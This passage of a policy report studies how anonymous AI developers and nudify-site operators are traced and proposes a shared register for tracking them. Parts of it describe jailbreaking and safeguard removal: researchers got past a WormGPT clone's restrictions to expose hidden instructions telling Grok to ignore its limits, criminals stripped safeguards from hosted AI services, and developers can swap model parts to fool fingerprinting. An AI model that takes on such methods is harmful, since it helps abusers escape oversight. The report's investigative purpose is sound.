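These accounts may all be partly right. One person could write the software while another sells credits and a company in a third country owns the domain. Cisco Talos's method of drawing a separate diamond for each participant in an attack would suit ClothOff well, with connections labelled "sells credits for" or "owns domain of". A single cluster for "the people behind ClothOff" would combine the developers with the resellers, and perhaps with a businessman whose company's name somebody borrowed. Kolina Koltai, a senior researcher at Bellingcat, said in CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency,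 researcher says* that it was unclear who was running the service.

### Sorting 181 nudify sites

Researchers have also used shared features to group a much larger number of sites. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the British research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found 181 sites that together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Four out of five hid the owner's details in the public records of domain registrations. The researchers collected technical data on all the sites and examined 28 of the busier ones by hand.

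They concluded that a smaller number of operators ran many of the sites. The table lists what they matched and why unrelated sites might also match.

| Shared feature | What ISD found | Why unrelated sites might share it |
|---|---|---|
| The small icon in the browser tab | At least 12 clusters of domains | A copied or purchased site template |
| IP address | Five clusters | A hosting company that puts many customers on one address |
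| Contact email | Five matches | Outsourced customer support |
| Company or terms of service | Three confirmations | Copied legal text, or a borrowed company name |

A combination of features is much more convincing than any one of them. Nine domains shared both an IP address and an icon, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for both. Another ten shared an IP address at Vercel, a hosting company that 28 of the 181 sites used. ISD counts this as a sign that the sites have the same operator, but Vercel's customers often share addresses, so it is weak evidence on its own. ISD also confirmed a connection between two sites by clicking through one site's pricing page, which redirected to the other.

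The most widely used services should get very little weight in linking sites, like the common tool in the invented clusters A to D. Cloudflare, which protects sites from attack and speeds up their delivery, served 104 of the 181 sites. An analyst who linked every pair of sites that used it would link 5,356 of the 16,290 possible pairs, or about a third. Most nudify sites also have certificates from one of two free, automated issuers, so a shared issuer is weak evidence too.

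Promotion can be misleading too. ISD found 77 posts on X with an identical set of hashtags, and suggested that the operators were coordinating or at least using the same tactics. But at least 12 of the sites had programmes that pay outsiders for bringing in customers, and one claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions. Matching posts could therefore come from one outsider promoting several competing services. Payment accounts can mislead in a similar way. One large site used a public form to recruit people to take payments into their personal accounts, so an investigator who traced a payment to one of these accounts would have found a recruit rather than the operator.

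The researchers identified 14 companies connected to the sites, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. One of the busiest sites had registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service fell under Estonian law. One company took the customers' money and another provided the service. Finding a company's name therefore often leads to more records rather than to a person.

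### Apps, advertisements and a reseller

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, linked an even larger group of products. According to the Taiwanese news report *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), the non-profit's researchers began with an app that offered hairstyles and outfits. People who installed it from the app store in the usual way saw only those features, but people who arrived through certain advertisements could see a second interface for making sexual images. The researchers connected 444 app records by examining configuration data on related websites. They also matched more than 84,000 advertisements published since January 2026, partly by their wording.

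The configuration data is probably better evidence than the matched advertisements, which could include some from imitators because advertisers copy each other's wording. Outsiders had to infer which advertisements belonged together, but Meta, which ran them, had the account records. It told reporters that it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts connected to the relevant web domains and had blocked 209 apps from advertising.

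*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. After reporters contacted the company, it removed the visible signs of its connection to the apps. This looks suspicious, though an uninvolved company might also want its name off them. The removal also left less evidence for later investigators to find. Operators in the ClothOff network made similar changes while Bellingcat was investigating. DrawNudes replaced the company listed on its site, and another company's website went offline. As with the stealth models' error messages, investigators need to save the evidence before they reveal their interest in it.

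A name in a company's records can also belong to an intermediary. *Broken Promises*, by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes a large set of nudify advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's public advertising library listed GatherOne as the advertiser and payer for all of them. GatherOne is an agency that Meta has authorised to place advertisements for Chinese clients, though an analyst could reasonably have concluded from the library that it made the apps. The Daily Herald reports that GatherOne ended advertising access for the client behind one of the apps, BAfter, and that reporters couldn't reach the app's developer. GatherOne presumably knows who that client was. Treating all its advertisements as one developer's would be the same mistake as treating OpenRouter's "Stealth" label as a developer.

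### How San Francisco found its defendants

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. He named some of them and listed others only as "Doe", the name American courts use for a defendant nobody has identified. A "Doe" is rather like one of Mandiant's UNC numbers. Lawyers can begin a case based on what someone did and replace the "Doe" with a name later.

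In March 2025, Chiu's office filed an amended complaint that named owners it previously couldn't identify and added more sites the defendants operated. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* reports that the office traced operators partly by contacting companies whose search engines or payment methods the sites relied on. Those companies had records of their customers, whereas journalists had looked at many of the same services from outside.

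Ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California by June 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some organisations that register domains had agreed to help. One defendant, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and paid $100,000. The remaining defendants included the companies Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, which Bellingcat had found listed on sites in the ClothOff network. The announcement did not mention BS Europe, whose owner denies any connection.

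In February 2026, Chiu said that his office had formally notified eight defendants, that two of them had settled, and that it was still trying to reach another (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The office expected to win by default, which happens when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more, including Itai Tech. A default judgment can help take a site down, but it isn't strong evidence that the attribution was right, because nobody has contested the attribution in court.

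The lawsuit has had practical results but has not ended the business. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found nudify services as entrenched as ever two years after the first cases in schools. A named operator can stay in a country that won't act, and a site that loses its domain can return under a new one. Recognising the same operator at the new address would still be useful, whether or not anyone knows who it is.

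### WormGPT as a shared brand

Sellers of criminal chatbots also hide, and they often use each other's names. WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safeguards, appeared on a hacking forum in the summer of 2023. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) reports that it was based on GPT-J, a freely available model, and cost €60 to €100 a month. One of its creators soon shut it down, but other people kept using the name, and Information Security Buzz describes WormGPT as having become more of a brand than a tool.

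Cato CTRL, the research team of a network-security company, gained access to two later versions of WormGPT to find out whether they were new models or existing ones with different instructions. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, a user called xzin0vich advertised one in October 2024, and a user called keanu advertised the other in February 2025. The researchers got past the restrictions on keanu's chatbot and read its hidden instructions. The chatbot was Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to ignore its usual limits. The one xzin0vich advertised ran on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

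Three products called WormGPT used three different models, and at least two of the sellers went by different names. An analyst who attributed all three to one maker because of the brand would probably be making a false merge. But the different models and names don't prove that the makers were different, because a seller can change models between releases, as Writer apparently did, and one person can have two forum accounts. On this evidence, an analyst should open a cluster for each seller and record the shared brand as a weak link.

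Identifying the underlying model was still useful. Defenders learned roughly what the chatbot could do, and xAI learned that someone was misusing its service. It might also have led to the seller. Keanu's chatbot sent its requests to xAI's servers, so xAI should have had a record of the account that paid for them, although that account could have been stolen. But Mixtral's weights are public, so if xzin0vich ran a downloaded copy, Mistral AI would have had no customer record to check.

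### Uploaders who keep the same name

Many people modify open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and publish the results under a pseudonym. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj studied 8,608 repositories of models altered to refuse fewer requests. In his tests, modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with about 19% for unmodified models. The top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of the downloads.

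There is a similar community around image models. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. Their makers typically use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that teaches an existing model a new face or style from a handful of pictures. Most of these models are on public marketplaces, where users also share the software and pictures needed to make more.

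An uploader who keeps one pseudonym has already done much of the analyst's clustering. All the releases are on one page, with dates, so anyone can study how the uploader's methods have changed. Someone who finds a hidden fault in one model knows which others to check first, even without the uploader's legal name. The uploader also has a reason to keep the account, because a new one would start with no followers or reputation.

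Models published under one pseudonym come from the same account, but not necessarily from the same developer. Several people may share the account, or its first owner may have sold it. Some uploaders mainly repackage other people's models, so the person who published a file may not be the one who altered it. Two accounts are also weak evidence of two developers, because accounts are free to open and one person could publish respectable models under a well-known name and harmful ones under a new account.

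Comparing the changes that each uploader made to the base model could help link such accounts, but tracing payments may be quicker. ISD found people on the message board 4chan who offered to make fake nudes and posted Patreon profiles or other ways to pay them. A payment company may know who these people are even if their followers know only a nickname.

### Labels assigned by AI companies

Companies that host AI models can see the accounts of people who misuse them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a scheme in which criminals used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, weakened the services' safeguards and resold the access. Microsoft tracked them as Storm-2139, a temporary label from the series it uses for hackers. It divided the network into those who created the tools, those who supplied them and those who used them to make harmful content, including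 fake sexual images of celebrities.

A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the network depended on. When the case became public in January 2025, members began to speculate about who the unnamed defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. The legal action had therefore given Microsoft a new source of evidence. In February, about two months after suing unknown people, Microsoft named four people in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam as developers of the tools. It said it had also identified two members in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. These remain Microsoft's allegations.

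Anthropic gives numbers to some of the groups that misuse its Claude models. In August 2025 it described GTG-2002, a criminal operation that had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In November it described GTG-1002, which had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic linked GTG-1002 to the Chinese state with high confidence but did not name a sponsor for GTG-2002. Both labels refer to people who used Claude, not to Anthropic, which developed it. A shared list would have to record users and developers separately, or an analyst looking up a harmful model could mistake its users for its developers.

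In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. It had connected the accounts through IP addresses, details of the requests and other traces of infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic said that some of these details led to particular employees of the accused developers.

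This is the closest parallel to clustering intrusions, because Anthropic started with thousands of accounts under false names and grouped them by shared traces. Its evidence could be very good, but nobody outside the company can check most of it. If several customers buy access through the same reseller, their requests may come from the same addresses, and an analyst could wrongly attribute all of them to the customer who is easiest to identify. Comparing the finished models would not settle the matter either, because Claude's answers are all over the internet, and a model trained on internet text can resemble Claude even if its developer never collected answers from Claude directly.

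### When only the output is left

In nearly all these cases, accounts, payments and servers linked the activity, and company records or insider testimony led to names. The model mattered most for WormGPT, where it showed what the sellers were really offering. It mattered less in the other cases partly because investigators usually started with a website or an account, whereas a victim often has only an image.

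Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) that nothing in these images shows which site made them. Chiu told Mantzarlis that this is partly why victims have found almost no legal remedy. Methods for recognising image generators might narrow the search, but they would probably not identify the service. Nudify tools are typically built on general image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to ISD, and fine-tuned versions of a known generator are the hardest to tell apart from it. An analyst who correctly recognised Stable Diffusion might still not know which of 181 sites had used it.

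The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, records the developer and deployer of the system in each incident. When nobody knows the developer, editors enter a general description such as "unknown deepfake technology developer". This is accurate and helps readers find similar incidents. But each description has its own page of incidents, much like a named company, so a fake nude made in a school and a forged video of a politician can appear together as if one developer were responsible for both.

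An activity cluster groups events that share features, whereas this label groups events that are missing the same piece of information. Mandiant avoids the problem by giving each unidentified cluster its own number. The database's editors could do the same, but they would need evidence to decide when to reuse a number, and a news story about a single fake image rarely contains any.

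## Whether a shared register of unidentified AI developers would work

A shared register would list anonymous releases and give a neutral number to each group that seems to come from one developer. The argument for copying this practice from computer security has five premises:

1. The same developer releases models more than once.
2. Something distinctive persists from one release to the next.
3. The developer can't cheaply change or fake it.
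4. Somebody can see enough releases to compare them.
5. The grouping is useful before anyone knows who the developer is.

Hacking groups satisfy all five reasonably well. AI developers are a more mixed case.

### A few models against hundreds of intrusions

A sceptic could fairly object that most records in the register would never contain more than one model. A busy hacking group may carry out hundreds of intrusions, while even a large AI company releases only a few major models a year. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Developers who use stealth previews also tend to identify themselves before they release anything else.

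Most hacking clusters also turn out not to matter, but Mandiant keeps them because nobody can tell in advance which ones will. Some AI developers do return under a new codename. Z.ai made both Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha, and Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) gives two codenames from the period of OpenAI's preview on OpenRouter, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha.

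A single model also offers far more evidence than a single intrusion. Anyone can ask it thousands of questions, whereas an intruder leaves only the traces that a victim's logs happen to catch. But all those answers are about one model. Suppose an analyst wants to measure a developer's usual habits, such as how often its models add a certain kind of comment to code. Let *B* be the variance (a measure of spread) between the developer's models, and *W* the variance between answers from one model. With *n* models and *m* answers from each, the variance of the analyst's estimate is

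*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

The table uses invented values of 1 for *B* and 100 for *W*, and treats traces of intrusions the same way as answers from models. A lower number means a better estimate.

| Evidence | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|
| One model, 100 answers | 2.00 |
| One model, 10,000 answers | 1.01 |
| Three models, 10,000 answers each | 0.34 |
| 200 intrusions, 20 traces each | 0.03 |

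The variance can't fall below 1 however many questions the analyst asks one model, because the answers don't show how much the next model will differ. Testing two more models cuts the variance by two-thirds. The intrusion analyst has only 4,000 traces but gets an estimate about eleven times better.

Even with only two or three models to compare, analysts can link two releases that share one very rare feature, such as the name of a private server in an error report. Testers can ask each model thousands of questions, which gives them more chances to find such a feature. Analysts should therefore look for rare features instead of trying to profile a developer's style from so few models.

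### What persists between releases

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models using a fingerprint based on the tokens each one favours. Models from the same developer had a similarity score of 0.38, against 0.22 for models with no documented relationship, so models do seem to carry some trace of their developer. But fine-tuned models with a shared base scored 0.39, and models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48. Two unrelated developers who train on the same public data could therefore produce models that are more alike than two models from one company.

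As with a popular base model, the analyst has to discount any similarities the shared data would explain and look for evidence outside the model. A shared architecture is less of a problem. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied image generators, including Playground v2, which has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion XL but was trained separately. Playground v2's fingerprint was as far from Stable Diffusion XL's as from those of two older Stable Diffusion families.

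### What a developer can change

Before OpenAI's preview in 2025, OpenRouter had about 24 hours to remove clues to the developer's identity. According to Roo Code, OpenRouter's staff disguised the error messages and changed message identifiers whose format pointed to OpenAI. Skilled users still recognised the tokenizer and the way the model called tools. The staff had expected this and only wanted to keep the secret for a two-week trial.

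A developer determined to hide could do more, and would have months to do it. Making changes before the next release is much less risky for an AI developer than replacing tools mid-operation is for a hacker, who may lose access to the victim's network. Chen and colleagues took one Stable Diffusion model and replaced its decoder, the part that produces the final picture, with the decoder from another version. Their system then attributed all 24 sets of images to the wrong family. It traced 551 of 576 sets from lightly modified or merged models to the right base model, but only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned for a style.

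Developers could most easily avoid recognition by switching to a different base model, but this is mainly practical for those who download their base models. A company that has spent heavily on training its own can't replace it after every release. The register would therefore work better for tracking such companies than for tracking someone who sells a repackaged chatbot. It would be useful to a regulator worried about powerful models, but to help the victim of a nudify service, investigators would still have to trace the operator through accounts and payments.

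### Who can see the releases

Downloadable models have one big advantage over intrusions. Two teams can run the same tests on a model file years apart and compare the results, but nobody can go back and observe an intrusion.

OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets a provider have its hosted model withdrawn at any time, with or without notice to users. It also forbids users to reverse engineer stealth models or "publicly disseminate confidential technical information" about their performance. It is unclear whether that covers the token counts that helped identify Pony Alpha, so a cautious university would probably ask its lawyers before publishing such counts.

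Many other models are in use where outsiders can't test them. A joint report by two US congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The register could cover only releases that somebody had noticed and could test. Security companies likewise can't cluster intrusions that nobody has detected.

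### Whether a number would be useful

A hacking cluster gives defenders servers to block and files to search for. Someone deciding whether to use an anonymous model could instead test it directly and ignore where it came from. This works well for ordinary faults but less well for a fault that only a certain phrase triggers, which testers will probably miss unless they have learned what to try from the developer's previous model.

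A register number would not help a business that wanted to send customers' data to an unidentified developer. European data-protection law requires the business to have a contract with a named processor, as The Next Web noted about Ox Alpha.

For most anonymous models, then, the register would add little. It would be useful for models that have hidden faults or dangerous abilities, or that people use to cause serious harm. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a US standards agency rated Zhipu's newest model the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far. If a model like that appeared without a named developer, governments would want to know whether the same developer had released others.

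### A sample record

The record below describes three invented releases, Lantern, Sedge and Marrow. Anyone could download Sedge, but the other two were available only through a hosting platform.

| Field | Record 0412 |
|---|---|
| Status | Activity cluster, developer unknown |
| Releases | Lantern (hosted, 3–19 February 2026), Sedge (downloadable, 11 June 2026), Marrow (hosted, from 2 October 2026) |
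| Reason for tracking | Lantern and Sedge write weak encryption when a request contains a certain phrase |
| Overlap, not a link | Marrow has the same output limit and a similar writing style to a model in record 0388 |

| Pair | Evidence | Confidence in one developer | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern and Sedge | Same token counts on 40 texts, matching no public model's tokenizer, and the same hidden fault | Moderate | Someone obtained Lantern's tokenizer and copied the fault after researchers described it in March |
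| Sedge and Marrow | Marrow's answers show that it descends from Sedge | Low, though high for a shared base | A stranger downloaded Sedge and trained it further |
| Lantern and Marrow | The same private server name in an error report | Moderate | One hosting company serves two developers |

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Editors saved Lantern's answers, token counts and error messages |
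| 20 June | Editors opened the record with Lantern and Sedge, at low confidence |
| 14 July | A second team checked Sedge against the saved counts, and editors raised the confidence to moderate |
| 9 October | Editors added Marrow |
| 30 October | Editors removed a matching knowledge cutoff as evidence for Sedge and Marrow, since Marrow would have inherited it |

The record gives a confidence level for each pair because a single figure for the whole group could mislead. Suppose "moderate" means 70%, and the editors are 70% sure that Lantern and Sedge have the same developer and 70% sure that Lantern and Marrow do. The probability that one developer made all three could then be anywhere from 40%, if the two links are never both wrong, to 70%, if they are always either both right or both wrong.

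The column of rival explanations should stop editors from just choosing the closest match. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could partly help with this. The method tests a pool of possible source models and returns a small set that should contain all the true sources at a chosen confidence level. Editors could list the whole set, although it would omit any source that wasn't in the pool.

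Ox Alpha and Union Alpha show why overlaps need a separate field. Union Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 16 September 2026, a few weeks after Ox Alpha. According to 华尔街见闻's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*, both models were free, aimed at coding and limited to 131,072 tokens of output, but Union Alpha's context window was a quarter the size of Ox Alpha's. Some users thought Union Alpha was a GLM model, and one thought it wrote like GPT. An editor could note the overlap for others to investigate without putting the two models in one record.

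### Rules for changing a record

Editors would save evidence from every eligible release immediately, but would open a numbered record only when two releases shared something that a public base model, a platform or common serving software didn't explain. Mandiant can open a cluster after a single intrusion, which is already a hostile act. A single anonymous model may be harmless, and it already has a codename people can use to discuss it.

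To merge two records, editors would need two kinds of evidence from separate sources, such as model weights and server traces, and a second team would have to repeat the tests where possible. Security companies seldom ask outsiders to repeat their work, because the data is private. A mistake also matters more in a small record. One wrong release out of three makes a third of a developer's record wrong, while one wrong intrusion out of 200 affects half a percent of a hacker group's record. Both old record numbers would stay searchable so that editors could undo a merger.

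*Promoting.* Unit 42's six-month wait makes sense for hackers who attack every week, but an AI developer might release nothing in that time. Instead, editors would write down in advance which features they expected the developer's next release to share with earlier ones. They would promote the record to a single developer only if a later release matched the prediction and they had ruled out the main rival explanations. Unit 42 also needs to know the motive, but the editors wouldn't, because a model's users reveal little about what its developer wants.

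The number would stay the same after promotion. Editors wouldn't add a country or company on technical evidence alone, and they would add a legal name only if the developer confirmed it or reliable documents, such as court or company records, established it. *DistDNA* (2026), a paper on recognising models from their answers, recommends similar safeguards before anyone acts on an attribution, including supporting documents or evidence from the weights, a calibrated statement of uncertainty, and a way for the accused to contest the finding.

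If a developer came forward, editors would close the record and publish how many of their links had been right. If a link turned out to be wrong, they would withdraw it but leave the number and the reason visible. After two years without a new release, they would mark the record dormant. Security companies often leave clusters open indefinitely, which is reasonable for hackers, but an open record could cast lasting suspicion on a developer who had only tried out a product. Closed records would also provide a dated list of guesses to compare with the answers, which is missing today.

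### Who could keep it

Each possible keeper can see only part of the evidence.

| Keeper | What it sees | What would discourage it from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platforms | Accounts, uploads and the developers of stealth models | Promises of confidentiality, and fear of losing business |
| Cloud providers | Who rents computers, and how many | Contracts with customers and the cost of checking them |
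| AI companies | Accounts that misuse or copy their own models | Antitrust law and trade secrets |
| Government institutes | Intelligence, and records they can legally demand | Secrecy rules and other governments' distrust |
| A neutral body | Public tests and whatever the others contribute | Little, but it can't compel anyone to contribute |

Platforms know the most about stealth models. OpenRouter warns users in its agreement that it may withhold a provider's name or origin at the provider's request. In August 2026, the payment company Stripe was buying OpenRouter. One company could therefore soon hold both hosting and payment records, though privacy rules may prevent it from combining them.

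AI companies would be poor judges of their competitors. In June 2026, the developer Nex accused the makers of the model Rio 3.5 of repackaging Nex's own model, Nex N2 Pro. Nex cited its analysis of the weights, which seemed to show that Rio was a merged model. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy* (2026) considered this serious evidence because anyone could check it, but noted that until someone did, it was still an interested party's analysis.

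Antitrust law also discourages AI companies from sharing what they know. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, shared only limited information about attempts to copy their models because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed. In 2014, US regulators addressed a similar worry by stating that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Congress wrote that protection into a law the next year, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The article recommends a similar statement and law for AI.

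A government institute could demand records, but the same government might use them to impose trade restrictions, so foreign companies would have a strong reason not to cooperate. A neutral body, such as a group of universities or a non-profit, is probably the best choice to run the tests and publish the records.

The neutral body could ask platforms whether a harmful model came from the same customer as another release. A yes or no answer would settle many doubtful links without directly naming the customer, but it could still reveal who the customer is. For example, after Z.ai had claimed Pony Alpha, a "yes" for Pony and Ox Alpha would have identified Ox Alpha's developer. Platforms should therefore answer only when there is evidence of serious harm, and should tell developers about the policy before they sign up.

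### Registers and sharing schemes in late 2026

Several organisations have proposed or built something similar, but none of the schemes below groups releases by an unknown developer.

*AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed national databases in which developers would have to register the most advanced models before deploying them publicly. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission. Both depend on developers reporting their own models, so they would help regulators notice that a model was unregistered but not identify who made it.

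Existing sharing schemes deal with attacks and software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents (CISA, 2025). The White House's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, and assigned the job to three government bodies (Cybersecurity Dive). In February 2026, the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). In July, the White House announced a group through which AI developers and essential services would share vulnerabilities found by AI (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

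The U.S. Congress has concentrated on distillation. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in April, would create a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of foreign people and organisations found to have copied American models without permission. It would also give AI companies a confidential way to report such copying to the Commerce Department. A House committee approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. In July, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) urged changes to protect legitimate research.

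Senators introduced their own bill in August, announced in Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). Another proposal, described in CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), would have the federal government write guidance on distillation attacks.

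Under the House bill, officials could infer that someone meant to copy a model from the pattern and timing of requests, the coordinated use of several accounts, and how well the activity fitted another model's development schedule. A hacking analyst would see all of these as reasons to group accounts, but under the bill they could also help put a named company on a public list and expose it to sanctions.

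In November 2026, the Trump administration was discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The public would learn which Chinese models companies know they are using, but the rule wouldn't help a company that had bought a renamed model without realizing it.

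### What a wrong name could cost

In January 2026, the head of one AI company accused another, Korea's Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air, which would have broken the rules of a government project for models trained from scratch. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he had found a similarity of 96.8% in some of the models' LayerNorm parameters, which are scaling numbers. Upstage's chief executive replied that these numbers are similar in almost any two models.

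Upstage held a public session the next day and, according to Digital Today, disclosed its training logs and saved versions of the model. The accuser apologised on the third day. *solar vs glm*, the technical write-up from his side, also concludes that LayerNorm alone can't show whether one model was derived from another.

Upstage could clear itself because it had made the model and kept the records. A company wrongly named as the developer of an anonymous model would have a harder time, because it can't use its own logs to prove that it didn't train another model. The real developer could clear the company by coming forward, but might prefer to stay silent.

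Trade restrictions make such mistakes much more serious. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others to its Entity List because of a "significant risk" that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule contains no claim that any chips had done so. The companies now need licences for all goods covered by the export rules, and officials will refuse them by default. The listing also includes an alias, so a careless entry in a register of names could conceivably lead officials to the wrong company.

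Losing access to computers could also slow a developer down. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If naming the wrong firm does 49 times as much harm as leaving the right one unnamed, editors should be more than 98% sure before they publish a name, and evidence from model fingerprints alone will rarely make them that sure.

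### Lawful reasons to stay anonymous

Many anonymous developers have done nothing wrong. Some want users to judge a model without being influenced by the company's name, and The Next Web calls this a legitimate way to test a model before launch. 极客公园 explains that anonymity also helps less familiar Chinese companies. Developers abroad may have heard of these companies but never tried their models, and a free model with a codename attracts more interest than one with an unfamiliar brand.

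Individuals can have stronger reasons to stay anonymous. A researcher might publish a model that answers questions their government censors, or an employee might work on a model at home and not want to involve their employer. Someone who uploads a legal but controversial model may fear harassment. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign literature, partly because authors may fear retaliation. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers model weights, but the reasons for wanting it are similar.

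A register without names could still expose a developer if it linked their anonymous model to an older one published under their real name. Editors should therefore leave out releases that show no sign of serious harm or dangerous ability. For an ordinary stealth preview, they could save the evidence privately and delete it when the developer comes forward or after a fixed period.

If the register reports that an error message linked two models, their developer can change the message before releasing a third. A rival could also copy a published fingerprint to frame someone else. Security companies take a similar risk when they publish indicators, but they can often justify it because defenders need those details to find an intruder. Users of an AI model mostly need to know about the fault and how sure the editors are of the link, not the full set of test questions.

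If editors kept all the questions secret, though, outsiders would have to trust them, as they now have to trust security companies. One compromise is to publish half the questions and keep the rest for the next release. Editors could publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden half when they first used it, then reveal the questions after closing the record. Anyone could then recompute the hash to check that the editors hadn't changed the questions to fit the result.
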